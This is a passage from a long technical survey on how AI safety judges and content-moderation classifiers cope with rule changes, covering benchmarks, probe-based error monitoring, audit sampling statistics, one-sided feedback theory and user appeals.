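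A judge can change many verdicts and still apply the lenient rules incorrectly. The benchmark that supplied the test cases includes human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard. For their main sample, Weng and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases where those labels agreed and where they differed. If the cases in this test had the same mix, people would have changed their verdict on about half. Claude-Haiku-4.5 would then have changed too few and DeepSeek-V3.2 too many. This comparison is rough because the human labellers used different rules.

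### Scoring both verdicts together

Song and colleagues designed their image benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, to catch judges that seem accurate but don't follow changes in the rules. Each of its 2,000 tests pairs an image with seven rules, one for each category of risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy.

The benchmark's main measure is a paired score. Each pair consists of two tests that use the same image and risk category but have opposite correct answers. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gets both tests right, averaged so that images with more pairs don't count more.

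Suppose half the tests call for a block. A judge that blocks everything is right on half the tests and has an F1 of 67%, but it gets no pair right. A judge that guesses by coin toss gets about 25% of pairs right. A judge that is right on 90% of tests, with independent errors, gets 81% of pairs right.

| Judge | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
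| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its verdict correctly when the rules changed. Larger general models did better, though Gemini 3 Flash still failed on about half the pairs. Newer models may do even better.

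The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs in which one set of rules allowed an image and another forbade it, and rewarded it for giving the image a higher "unsafe" score under the rules that forbade it. When they left out this comparison but kept the extra training examples, the model's F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. PolicyShiftGuard's paired score was 74% for kinds of rules it had seen in training and 70% for new ones, so it had learned more than a fixed set of answers.

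Step-by-step reasoning helped some models that had no special training. It raised the paired score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 19% to 30%, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they deleted rules. But it increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds, and a platform that checks millions of items a day could hardly use it on all of them. PolicyShiftGuard did worse when the researchers trained it to reason before answering.

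The paired score doesn't show whether a judge blocked both times or passed both times, but the other measures sometimes do. On the first half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 50% accuracy and 66% F1, almost exactly what it would get by blocking everything. On the half with unfamiliar rules, Qwen3.5-2B scored 49% accuracy and zero F1, so it correctly blocked almost nothing. The first model would wrongly block content after the rules were loosened, and the second would wrongly pass content after they were tightened.

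### Whether loosening is harder to follow than tightening

A judge that is given one version of the rules at a time doesn't see the previous version. Switching from lenient to strict rules would therefore change the same verdicts as switching from strict to lenient, but in the opposite direction, apart from random variation. The direction of the switch can matter only because training has already taught the judge what is normally allowed. Loosening the rules requires it to pass content it learned to block, and tightening them requires the reverse.

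*SingGuard* tests both loosened and tightened rules, using 500 examples for each of the four groups that a rule change creates. For newly allowed items, it leaves out the rule that would normally forbid the item and supplies only unrelated rules. For newly forbidden items, it adds a rule against something normally acceptable. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

| Judge | Still allowed | Newly allowed | Still forbidden | Newly forbidden |
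|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 73.8% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 93.2% | 73.6% | 64.8% | 51.8% |
| SingGuard, answering at once | 89.2% | 68.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% |
| SingGuard, reasoning first | 91.6% | 72.2% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

All the judges were more accurate on newly allowed items than on newly forbidden ones, but they also tended to pass items in general. Qwen3-VL-8B blocked only about half of the items that were forbidden all along. It is fairer to compare changed and unchanged items with the same correct verdict. By this measure, loosening reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy more than tightening did. Its accuracy was about 21 points lower on newly allowed items than on items allowed all along (73.8% versus 94.4%), and about 14 points lower on newly forbidden items than on items forbidden all along (38.0% versus 52.4%).

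By this measure, every judge in the study lost 19 to 21 points when the rule was loosened. When it was tightened, the four general models lost slightly less, 12 to 16 points, while SingGuard lost about the same, 19 to 22 points depending on how much it reasoned. With 500 examples in each group, gaps of a few points could be due to chance, and the changed items may have been harder than the unchanged ones.

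SingGuard's training also helped less than its headline results suggest. Its reasoning version caught 57% of newly forbidden items, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but its accuracy gain was even larger on items that were forbidden all along. On newly allowed items, it did no better than Qwen3-VL-8B. The training seems to have made it better at blocking in general without making it much better at following rule changes.

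In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to what happens when a company revises its rules. They wrote five sets of rules, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a picture of a kiss. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one set and then gave it the text of another set. They tested it on about 120 images that people had labeled under each set.

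The model trained on the strictest rules still blocked 59% of the images when the written rules allowed all of them. The original model already blocked 53%, so most of that wasn't due to the new training. The model trained on the rules that allow everything made the opposite error and passed every image under every set of rules. This is an extreme case, because every answer in its training was "safe" and it could get them all right without looking at the image or the rules.

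The two strictest rule sets make a better comparison because both forbid some images and allow others. When Piao and colleagues loosened the rules by giving the second-strictest set to the model trained on the strictest, its F1 was 73.0%, 0.7 points below the model trained on the second-strictest set (73.7%). When they tightened the rules by giving the strictest set to the model trained on the second-strictest, its F1 was 58.4%, 26 points below the model trained on the strictest set (84.4%).

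This is the reverse of the pattern for general models in *SingGuard*, so the evidence doesn't show that judges in general adapt less well to loosening than to tightening. The result probably depends on the size of the change, which rules change, and how readily the judge blocked things before the change. None of these experiments tested an ordinary classifier, one without any rules in its input, on both a loosening and a tightening of the same size.

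### Starting with stricter rules

Companies can choose whether their rules are more likely to tighten or loosen later. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a rule-reading judge that anyone can download. Developers supply their own rules, and the model reasons about them before it gives a verdict. OpenAI uses a similar judge internally, called Safety Reasoner, and said it can update that judge's rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

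If most of those adjustments loosen the rules, a judge that fails to follow them will mainly cause refusals that the company no longer wants. The company would still have to tighten the rules if a new danger appeared that the strict rules didn't cover.

Reading the rules doesn't always make a judge more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every item is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal judge should assess.

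Those smaller classifiers can become out of date too. After a loosening, they would send the main judge some items that no longer need checking, which wastes computing power, but the main judge can still allow them. After a tightening, they might not send newly forbidden items at all, and the main judge could not block those items however well it followed the new rules.

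## A monitor that watches passed and blocked items separately

Reasoning about every item is too expensive for many platforms, so they will keep using classifiers whose rules come from training. Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), corrects and monitors such a classifier without retraining it. Each verdict can be wrong in only one way. A wrong "safe" verdict passes an item that should be blocked, and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks an item that should pass. RCV therefore treats the classifier's passes and blocks as two streams and estimates the errors in each.

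### From internal state to corrected verdict

The researchers tested three judges, Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver. Each is a language model that its developers fine-tuned to decide whether an AI assistant's answer to a prompt is safe. Sandoval and Topcu expected such a model to still compute many features of a text that do not affect its safety verdict. If it does, a much smaller model could use those features to apply a different set of rules.

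To find out which verdicts were wrong, the researchers first had GPT-5-Nano, a general language model, read the written rules and label about 28,000 prompt-answer pairs from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Its labels matched those of human annotators 92% of the time on the first dataset and 93% on the second. The researchers counted a judge's verdict as wrong whenever it differed from GPT-5-Nano's label.

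They then recorded each judge's internal state, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, as it gave its verdict. They trained two probes on these lists, one using only items the judge had passed and the other using only items it had blocked. Each probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies every number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the verdict is correct.

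The next step, calibration, uses separate examples to adjust these probabilities. When a calibrated probe rates verdicts as 80% likely to be correct, about 80% of them are. Each stream needs its own adjustment. Suppose a single probe served both streams, and 90% of the items with a certain score were passes. If 95% of those passes but only 60% of the blocks were correct, a shared calibration would give the average, 91.5%, which is nearly right for the passes but more than 30 points too high for the blocks.

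Finally, RCV reverses any verdict that the probe rates as less than 50% likely to be correct.

| Dataset | Judge | Agreement with the rules, before → after | Share of wrong passes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% |
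| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% |

In all 60 comparisons, separate probes agreed with the rules more often than a single shared probe did. The corrections raised the share of harmless items blocked in three of the six rows, by up to seven points, and lowered it in the other three.

The judge's internal state mattered most for correcting wrong passes. With only the judge's confidence score as input, the probes corrected 22% of Llama-Guard-3's wrong passes on PKU-SafeRLHF, down from 70%. The judges had passed much of the harmful material confidently, so their scores gave little sign of a mistake. A company that rents a judge over the internet usually can't read its internal state and would have to use the weaker, score-only probes.

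"Agreement with the rules" here means agreement with GPT-5-Nano's reading of them. On WildGuardMix, WildGuard's agreement with the human annotators fell from 98.7% of items before the correction to 95.7% afterwards. The probes had copied GPT-5-Nano's labels even where people disagreed.

### A clause that two judges had never learned

The experiment closest to a tightening concerns a clause that forbids an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer itself contains nothing harmful. WildGuard's training had covered this. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver had been trained only to detect harmful content, so the clause was a new prohibition for them.

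On PKU-SafeRLHF, these two judges caught violations of the new clause about twelve points less often than violations of the clauses they knew. RCV reduced that gap to 1.8 points or less. On WildGuardMix, RCV also caught more violations of both kinds, but a gap remained. WildGuard already caught 91% of violations of the new clause on PKU-SafeRLHF, and RCV made no measurable difference.

Most of the improvement came from the new clause having more wrong passes to correct, rather than from anything special the probes had learned about it. RCV's probes for Beaver corrected 81% of its wrong passes, and correcting that share under every clause would by itself shrink a gap of twelve points to about 2.3. For Beaver, Sandoval and Topcu found no clear difference between the share corrected under the new clause and under the familiar ones. For Llama-Guard-3, the share was seven points higher under the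 new clause on PKU-SafeRLHF, but this difference didn't recur on WildGuardMix.

The result shows that a company can add a prohibition to an existing judge without retraining the judge, provided the company has labels that reflect the prohibition. GPT-5-Nano's rules included the clause from the start, so the probes were not tested on a revision. The researchers also did not remove a clause to see whether RCV could correct the resulting wrong blocks.

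### How the alarm works

RCV also uses the probes to raise an alarm when a judge starts making more mistakes. In each stream, it counts the verdicts that the probe rates below 50%, which RCV reverses, and those rated below 95%. The second count makes the alarm more sensitive because it includes verdicts that the probe rates as only slightly doubtful.

A small rise in any of these four counts could be chance, so RCV accumulates evidence over many items with a cumulative-sum test. Suppose a probe normally rates 5% of verdicts below the cutoff, and the test is set to detect a rise to 8%. Each low rating adds ln(0.08/0.05), or 0.47, to a running total, and each remaining item adds ln(0.92/0.95), or about −0.032. The total can't fall below zero. At the normal rate it loses about 7 points per 1,000 items on average, so it stays near zero, while at 8% it gains about 8. The alarm goes off when the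 total passes a threshold.

The normal rates come from the first 2,000 items of a clean stream, so they are only estimates. To set the thresholds, the researchers simulated 4,000 streams of 19,000 items each, in 400 groups that allowed for different possible values of the normal rates. They accepted thresholds that produced no false alarms in at least 70% of the groups.

### Detection in both directions

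For the detection tests, the researchers used Llama-Guard-3 on WildGuardMix and kept ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, out of the probes' initial training. After 2,000 clean items, they mixed in material from one of these categories, raising its share of the traffic steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They ran the test ten times for each category.

The alarm went off in all 100 runs, always in the stream of passed items. The median share of injected material at the first alarm was 11.5%. On this schedule, the share reached that level about 7,300 items after the injection began, when the stream had included roughly 420 injected items.

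None of the ten categories caused more wrong blocks than wrong passes, so Sandoval and Topcu built streams to test that case. They collected items that the judge blocked but GPT-5-Nano labeled safe, then made a second collection using human labels instead. The alarm went off in all ten runs with each collection, at a median injected share of 5.7%, and always first in the stream of blocked items.

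The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic (15.6%). The researchers had used 30 of those runs to choose the monitor's settings, so the other 60 are a fairer test, and 10 of them had false alarms. All 90 runs were variations on a single stream, so they are weak evidence of the rate on other traffic. A simpler monitor of the judge's confidence scores also detected all 100 harm campaigns, slightly later but with no false alarms.

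A false-alarm rate of 15.6% would be a burden on a large platform. The invented platform's million items a day would make up about 53 streams of 19,000 items. With the same settings and the same rate, the platform could expect around eight false alarms a day, each of which would start an audit.

### Why 5.7% and 11.5% are not comparable

The typical alarm for missed harm came at a lower rate of actual mistakes than the alarm for over-blocking, even though over-blocking had the lower median. The two medians measure different things. Every item in the over-blocking streams was a wrong block, by construction, but the harm categories also contained harmless material, and the judge correctly blocked much of the rest. It passed between 10.5% and 40.9% of the harmful items, depending on the category. When injected material reached 11.5% of traffic, wrong passes from that material therefore made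 up at most about 4.7% of all items, and closer to 1% for some categories.

That doesn't prove the opposite either, because the result also depends on the size of each stream. If a judge blocks 100 of every 1,000 items, 57 extra wrong blocks would make up 36% of the blocked stream, while 57 extra wrong passes would make up 6% of the passed stream. The probes may also have found one kind of mistake easier to recognise than the other. A fair comparison would inject equal numbers of wrong passes and wrong blocks of similar difficulty.

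The over-blocking streams also differ from a pure loosening of the rules, which leaves the block rate unchanged. In these streams, each injected item added a block, so the block rate rose along with the errors.

### Repairs, and a retraining that blocked too much

After an alarm, RCV calls for an audit of 300 items at the current mix of traffic. It retrains the probes on the labels from this audit and tests them on another 300 items. It accepts the new probes if, compared with before the drift, recall is no more than five points lower and the share of harmless items blocked is no more than five points higher. If the probes fail, the audit can grow to 1,200 items.

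This repaired 79 of 100 episodes within the budget, 64 of them after the first audit. It used a median of 600 labels, including those for the test items. With every available label, 87 episodes passed.

"Repaired" overstates the improvement in some of these cases. The new probes had higher recall than the old ones on the test items in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change across all 79 was 1.4 points. Individual test readings had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the five-point tolerance, so chance must have decided some of the outcomes.

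Repeated repairs also made the alarm less sensitive, because RCV treats the new mix of traffic as normal after each repair. The researchers ran five chains of successive campaigns, and two ended with a campaign that set off no alarm. In one of these, fraud arrived after four repairs, when more than half of the reference traffic was material from earlier attacks. Without an alarm there was no audit, so an operator couldn't have known whether the fraud was getting through.

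When new probes can't repair an episode, the last resort is to fine-tune the judge. Sandoval and Topcu tried this on one disinformation episode, training the judge five times on the same 480 labelled items with different random seeds. To pass, a system had to catch at least 76.1% of unsafe items and block no more than 6.9% of harmless ones.

| System | Unsafe items caught | Harmless items blocked | Result |
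|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 76.4% | 4.7% | Passed |
| Original judge with new probes | 78.4% | 3.3% | Passed |
| Fine-tuned judge | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% | Failed in four of five runs |
| Fine-tuned judge with new probes | 79.2% | 3.3% | Passed in all five runs |

Retraining the judge to catch more violations made it block too much in four of the five runs. Adding probes reversed many of those wrong blocks, but also let through some of the extra violations the retrained judge had caught. AMARIS had the opposite problem when a broad penalty on refusals made its model too willing to answer dangerous questions.

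The first two rows show that this judge may not have needed fine-tuning. The episode had reached that last resort because the judge kept failing the 300-item test. That test contained only 47 unsafe items, so missing one lowered recall by more than two points. On the larger 2,820-item test in the table, even the original judge met the standard.

### If the rules change and the traffic does not

All the detection tests changed the traffic and kept the rules fixed. The probes' ratings and the block rate depend only on the items, so changing only the rules would leave all four counts unchanged, and the alarm would go off about as often as it does on clean traffic.

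In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, a study of models that rank stocks, Sanderink (2026) proved that this limit also applies to monitors that pool a fixed model's predictions of its own errors. In a test on images, pooled predictions scored 0.955 when the images had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored exactly 0.5 when only the labels had changed.

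Solozobov (2026) found the same blind spot in fraud detection, using data on about 590,000 transactions, in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

The probes' estimates of the error rate would also go out of date. While a probe is calibrated, its average rating equals the share of verdicts that are correct. Suppose 97% of a judge's passes are correct, and tightened rules then forbid 2% of the passed items, all of which had been passed correctly. The true share drops to 95%, but the probe's average stays at 97%. If the rules were loosened instead, the probe for blocked items would overstate the share of correct blocks in the same way.

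Outdated probes could even make the judge worse. When the rules tighten, an overcautious judge might already be blocking some of what the new rules forbid. Probes trained on the old rules would treat those blocks as mistakes and reverse some of them, creating wrong passes. When the rules loosen, the probes could turn a lenient judge's correct passes into wrong blocks.

Overseers who know they have changed the rules could avoid this by relabelling the training examples and fitting new probes, which takes far less computing power than retraining the judge. In Sandoval and Topcu's setup, GPT-5-Nano could do the relabelling from the revised rules. But RCV starts an audit only after an alarm, and a rule change alone won't reliably set one off, so the overseers would have to start the update themselves.

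## Which direction is easier to detect from deployment data

If overseers have to start the update themselves, they need to check whether the judge is applying the new rules. The most direct way is to audit its verdicts, but what an audit finds depends on which verdicts it samples. Most judges block only a small share of what they check, so the wrong blocks that follow a loosening are concentrated in a small group, while the wrong passes that follow a tightening are scattered through a large one. This makes a missed loosening easier to detect, provided that somebody audits the blocked items.

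### What an audit of 500 items finds

Suppose that a judge blocks a share f of all items, and that a rule change reverses the correct verdict for a share δ of all items. Suppose also that the judge was perfect under the old rules. After a tightening, the newly forbidden items are all among those the judge passes, so

share of passes that are wrong = δ / (1 − f).

After a loosening, the newly allowed items are all among those it blocks, so

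share of blocks that are wrong = δ / f.

For equal δ, the second share is (1 − f)/f times the first.

The invented platform blocks 2% of its items, and each rule change affects 0.2% of all items. Errors therefore make up about 0.2% of passes after the tightening and 10% of blocks after the loosening. Overseers who audit 500 passes will find one error on average, and more than a third of the time they will find none. If they audit 500 blocks instead, they will find 50 errors on average. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, they would need to check about 1,470 passes but only 29 blocks.

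The next table keeps δ at 0.2% and varies the share of items blocked.

| Share of items blocked | Errors in 500 passes after a tightening | Errors in 500 blocks after a loosening |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 50 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 98% | 50 | 1.0 |

The advantage reverses when the judge blocks more than half of the items it receives. This could happen if another system sends it only suspicious material, as OpenAI's small classifiers do for the company's internal judge.

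Real rule changes may also differ in size. A loosening can affect at most the items the judge was blocking, which make up 2% of all items on the invented platform, but a tightening can affect far more. If the overseers banned something that made up 5% of all items, an audit of 500 passed items would find about 26 errors.

Real judges also make mistakes before the rules change, so overseers have to detect an increase in the error rate. Suppose that 10% of blocks and 0.2% of passes were already wrong, and that the rule change doubles whichever rate it affects. With the usual statistical standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, overseers would need to check about 200 blocks from before a loosening and 200 from after it. To detect a tightening, they would need to check about 11,700 passes from each period.

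The auditors' own mistakes increase the difference. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to forbidden content. It shows that when violations are rare, the labeller's false positives matter more than the violations it misses. If 0.1% of content is forbidden and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false.

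On the invented platform, an auditor who wrongly objects to 1% of correct verdicts would report six errors in 500 passes, of which only one would be real. In 500 blocks, the same auditor would report about 55 errors, of which 50 would be real. Overseers can correct for the false-positive rate, but they have to know it precisely. If they assumed 1% and the true figure was 1.1%, their corrected estimate of real errors would be about 49% too high for passes but only 1% too high for blocks.

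To find more of the rare violations, Pinterest samples items with many views and high risk scores more often, then weights the results to correct for this. Over a year, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. After a tightening, the risk scores might be out of date too, because they come from the models that enforce the rules. When Dobi and colleagues simulated less accurate scores, the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8% and the margin of error grew by 63%, but the estimate stayed almost unbiased. Outdated scores would therefore make the audit less efficient but add little bias, as long as the labeller had the new rules.

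### When nobody checks the blocked items

Pinterest's method samples only content that users saw. If a filter removes a post before anyone views it, the post can't enter the sample, so this audit can find wrong passes but not that kind of wrong block. Meta's precision audits cover only items the company acted on, so they can't find wrong passes. A company that runs only one of these audits can miss changes in the other direction, however common the errors are.

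People may also stop attempting what the judge used to block. If 90% of the users who would post newly allowed items have given up, the invented platform's wrong blocks fall from 2,000 a day to 200, and an audit of 500 blocks finds five or six. That is still more than the one error found in 500 passes, and auditing blocks keeps finding more errors until about 98% of those users have given up. But posts that nobody wrote don't appear in the audit, so the stale judge will look less restrictive than it is. Training an assistant with a stale reward model has a similar effect, because the assistant rarely produces the answers that the reward model would wrongly penalise.

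In other cases, the block prevents anyone from learning whether it was necessary. If a judge stops an AI agent from running a command, nobody sees what the command would have done.

### Feedback only from accepted items

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and is told the correct answer only for those it accepts. Someone who throws an apple away untasted never finds out whether it was good. They converted a learner designed for full feedback into one that works with this one-sided feedback, and counted wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections.

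Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Suppose that, with full feedback, a learner would wrongly accept at most M₊ items and wrongly reject at most M₋. Over T items with one-sided feedback, the converted learner makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes.

Each wrong acceptance counts once, because the learner immediately gets the correct answer. The learner can discover a wrong rejection only by sometimes accepting an item it would normally reject.

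A rough calculation explains the square root. If the learner makes such an exception with probability p, it may wrongly accept up to pT items. It repeats each wrong rejection about 1/p times before an exception reveals it. The total, pT + M₋/p, has a minimum of 2√(T × M₋) at p = √(M₋/T). For a million items, with M₊ and M₋ both equal to 10, the limit rises from 20 mistakes with full feedback to about 6,335.

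Long and colleagues also proved a lower limit on mistakes, which shows that a better algorithm can't always avoid the extra mistakes caused by missing feedback. Suppose that every deterministic learner with full feedback makes at least M₊ wrong acceptances or at least M₋ wrong rejections. With one-sided feedback, every learner's expected number of mistakes is then at least half the smaller of M₊ and ½√(T × M₋).

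Raman and colleagues give two examples that resemble a small loosening and a small tightening. In the first, exactly one kind of item is good and the learner doesn't know which. With one-sided feedback, its expected mistakes grow with the square root of T. In the second, exactly one kind is bad, so the learner can accept everything until its first mistake, which reveals the bad kind. With full feedback, one mistake is enough in either example. So if an operator learns only from what its judge passes, a tightening is easier to detect, which is the opposite of the audit result.

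These limits assume that the correct rule stays fixed during learning, so the learner has to start again when the rule changes. Almost all earlier methods made their exceptions at random, but Chase and Mehalel (2025) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a deterministic learner can learn anything a randomised one can under a fixed rule.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named a related problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. Researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases that person, so they can't test a model on everyone who came before the court. The paper proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and has the model choose more of them to detain, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers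 can then compare how many of the people released by the model and by the stricter judge fail to return.

Contraction needs decision-makers who disagree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if every expert makes the decision that hides the outcome for a certain group, nobody from that group appears in the labelled data. A stale judge that blocks every newly allowed item creates the same gap, because there isn't a more lenient judge to compare it with.

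A platform can often avoid one-sided feedback by keeping its blocked posts and paying reviewers to label them. A reviewer can usually read a blocked post and decide whether it breaks the current rules, whereas a file can't show whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. One-sided feedback is more of a problem for operators who rely on users to find mistakes. Raman and colleagues give the example of spam filters, where people seldom check the rejected messages.

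Drug-detection dogs provide feedback in the other direction. An alert often leads to a search, which shows officers what was in the car, while a car the dog passes usually drives away unsearched. Officers can therefore discover that a dog is alerting to legal cannabis, but they get no similar evidence about fentanyl it hasn't learned to detect.

### Appeals and reports

User complaints can reveal errors without an audit. After a loosening, a person whose post the judge blocked has a direct reason to appeal. If the judge leaves up a post that a tightening has newly forbidden, the person who posted it has no reason to complain, so the operator depends on someone else to see and report it.

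Official records also omit wrong passes. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms submit a statement of reasons to a public database for each moderation action that affects users. A wrong pass leaves no statement because the platform took no action. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements of reasons from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Earlier studies that they review found that platforms mostly cite their terms of service for removals without naming the exact provision, so outsiders can't easily identify removals under a clause that has changed.

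User reports reveal only some wrong passes. Dobi and colleagues note that users under-report many harms, and some don't report forbidden content because they were looking for it. Across Pinterest's rules, the number of confirmed reports correlated only weakly with how often people saw forbidden content. Reports are even less likely to reveal a tightening for an AI assistant, because the only person who sees a newly forbidden answer is often the one who asked for it.

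People can report a post without knowing the rules. Users reported the Squidward post four times before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. A new ban may therefore not change the number of reports much, but the share that reviewers uphold should rise if they apply the new rules. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had reported social media content and found that platforms' opaque procedures left gaps in their understanding of how reporting works.

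Appeals depend more on users knowing the rules. A user who doesn't know about a new exception may accept a removal as correct, and nobody could cite Meta's secret exception for discussing prisoners' conditions. If the company announces a loosening, it can compare the success rate of appeals under the affected clause before and after the announcement. A sudden rise would be strong evidence that the judge is still applying the old clause, but the rate may not change if the reviewers are out of date too.

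*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper by three authors at Meta, shows what an operator can conclude when only some users complain. Successful appeals give a minimum number of wrong blocks, and confirmed reports give a minimum number of wrong passes, because each genuine correction proves that at least one error occurred. People who complain aren't a representative sample, so these counts can't be used to estimate the totals.

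In one example, a company removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If its target allows an error rate of 3%, it has missed the target unless more than 36% of the reversals happened for some reason other than a mistaken removal. The company doesn't have to wait for all the appeals, because the first 30,000 reversals of mistaken removals use up the 3% allowance.

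Agarwal and colleagues don't count a reversal as an admission of error if the rules changed after the removal. An operator looking for a stale judge should therefore count only removals made after the new rules took effect.

On the hypothetical platform, 2,000 of the 20,000 daily blocks are wrong after the rules are loosened. If the target allows an error rate of 5%, more than half of the wrongly blocked users would have to win appeals before the operator could prove from those appeals that the judge had missed the target. If only 5% of them won, successful appeals would amount to 0.5% of blocks, and the operator couldn't tell whether the remaining blocks were right.

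After a tightening, the platform can run the corresponding check on recall, which is at most the number of blocks divided by the sum of blocks and confirmed misses. To disprove a claim of 95% recall, the platform would need confirmed reports of more than half of its 2,000 wrong passes. Both checks need complaints about a similar share of errors, but people affected by a loosening have a stronger reason to complain.

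### Why automatic monitors miss a rule change

When only the rules change, a judge's inputs and scores stay the same, so monitors that rely on them miss the change. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detection methods that don't use labels often assume that the inputs and the correct answers change together. Methods that compare a judge's error rates over time don't need that assumption, but they do need labels made under the new rules, because older labels would make the judge appear as accurate as before.

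Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks five kinds of change in online toxicity, including the risk of missed violations. Its method found risks that a general monitor missed, and updating the model on examples the method selected raised recall from 71% to 85% in one test. However, the tests covered changes in content but not in the rules.

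### Re-judging stored items

Monitoring methods usually have to detect whether and when something has changed. Overseers who revise a rule already know the date and exact wording of the change, so they can start by looking for the items most likely to have changed status, without waiting for an alarm.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the effect of a rule change using a "golden set" of content that experts have labelled carefully. Each label is tied to a particular version of the rules, and experts label the same content again when the rules change. Comparing the old and new labels shows which items became forbidden and which became allowed, before anyone changes the systems that enforce the rules. Pinterest then tests its human reviewers and language models against the new labels.

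To find out whether a judge is stale, overseers should score newly forbidden and newly allowed items separately, because there are so few of them that overall accuracy can stay high even when the judge gets them wrong. A golden set is built to include a larger share of rare and difficult content than ordinary traffic, so it can't by itself show how many errors the judge makes each day.

Overseers can therefore search stored traffic as well, by keyword and similarity, as moderators do with CaseLaw's library of past cases. Lu and colleagues also recommend recording every affected case and label change, so that others can trace how the revision altered past verdicts.

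A search like this can remove much of the disadvantage in detecting a tightening. Suppose the invented platform's search selects 9,800 of its 980,000 daily passes, including 1,500 of the 2,000 newly forbidden items. A random audit of 500 selected items would find about 77 errors instead of one. The other 500 errors would be among the 970,200 unselected items, where a random audit of 500 items would have only a 23% chance of finding any. If the missed items use coded language or memes, as some Holocaust denial did, a search for obvious terms could make the problem look smaller than it is.

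A rule-reading judge can help with the search by checking each stored item under both versions of the rules, so that people review only the items on which its two verdicts differ. If it caught all 2,000 changed items among a million but also changed its verdict at random on 1% of the others, reviewers would receive almost 12,000 items. About one in six would be a real change, compared with one in 500 in the original traffic. The search would work less well if the judge kept its old verdicts despite the edit, as DynaGuard often did when researchers deleted the rule that an item broke.

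The same search works after a loosening only if the operator has kept the blocked items. An AI company may have the request that its assistant refused but not the answer the assistant would otherwise have given. Reviewers can still decide from the request whether the new guidelines allow an answer, but they would need to generate an answer to test how a reward model scores it.

Re-judging also requires the operator to know that its judge is applying different rules from the ones it intends. Meta couldn't have started such a search when its guidance on prisoners went missing, because it didn't know its moderators were working without that guidance.

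## Which direction is more dangerous

The sooner overseers find that a judge is stale, the less harm it does, but the harm also depends on how many errors the judge makes and how much each one costs. A rough estimate multiplies the three:

total harm = errors per day × cost per error × days until corrected.

Suppose the invented platform's judge makes 2,000 errors a day after either kind of rule change. After a tightening, each wrong pass does 10 units of harm, and the harm is obvious enough that the platform fixes the judge in 60 days. The total is 2,000 × 10 × 60, or 1.2 million units. After a loosening, each wrong block does only 1 unit of harm, but nobody fixes the judge for three years, so the total is 2,000 × 1 × 1,095, or 2.19 million units. The harm from wrong blocks reaches the tightening's total after 600 days.

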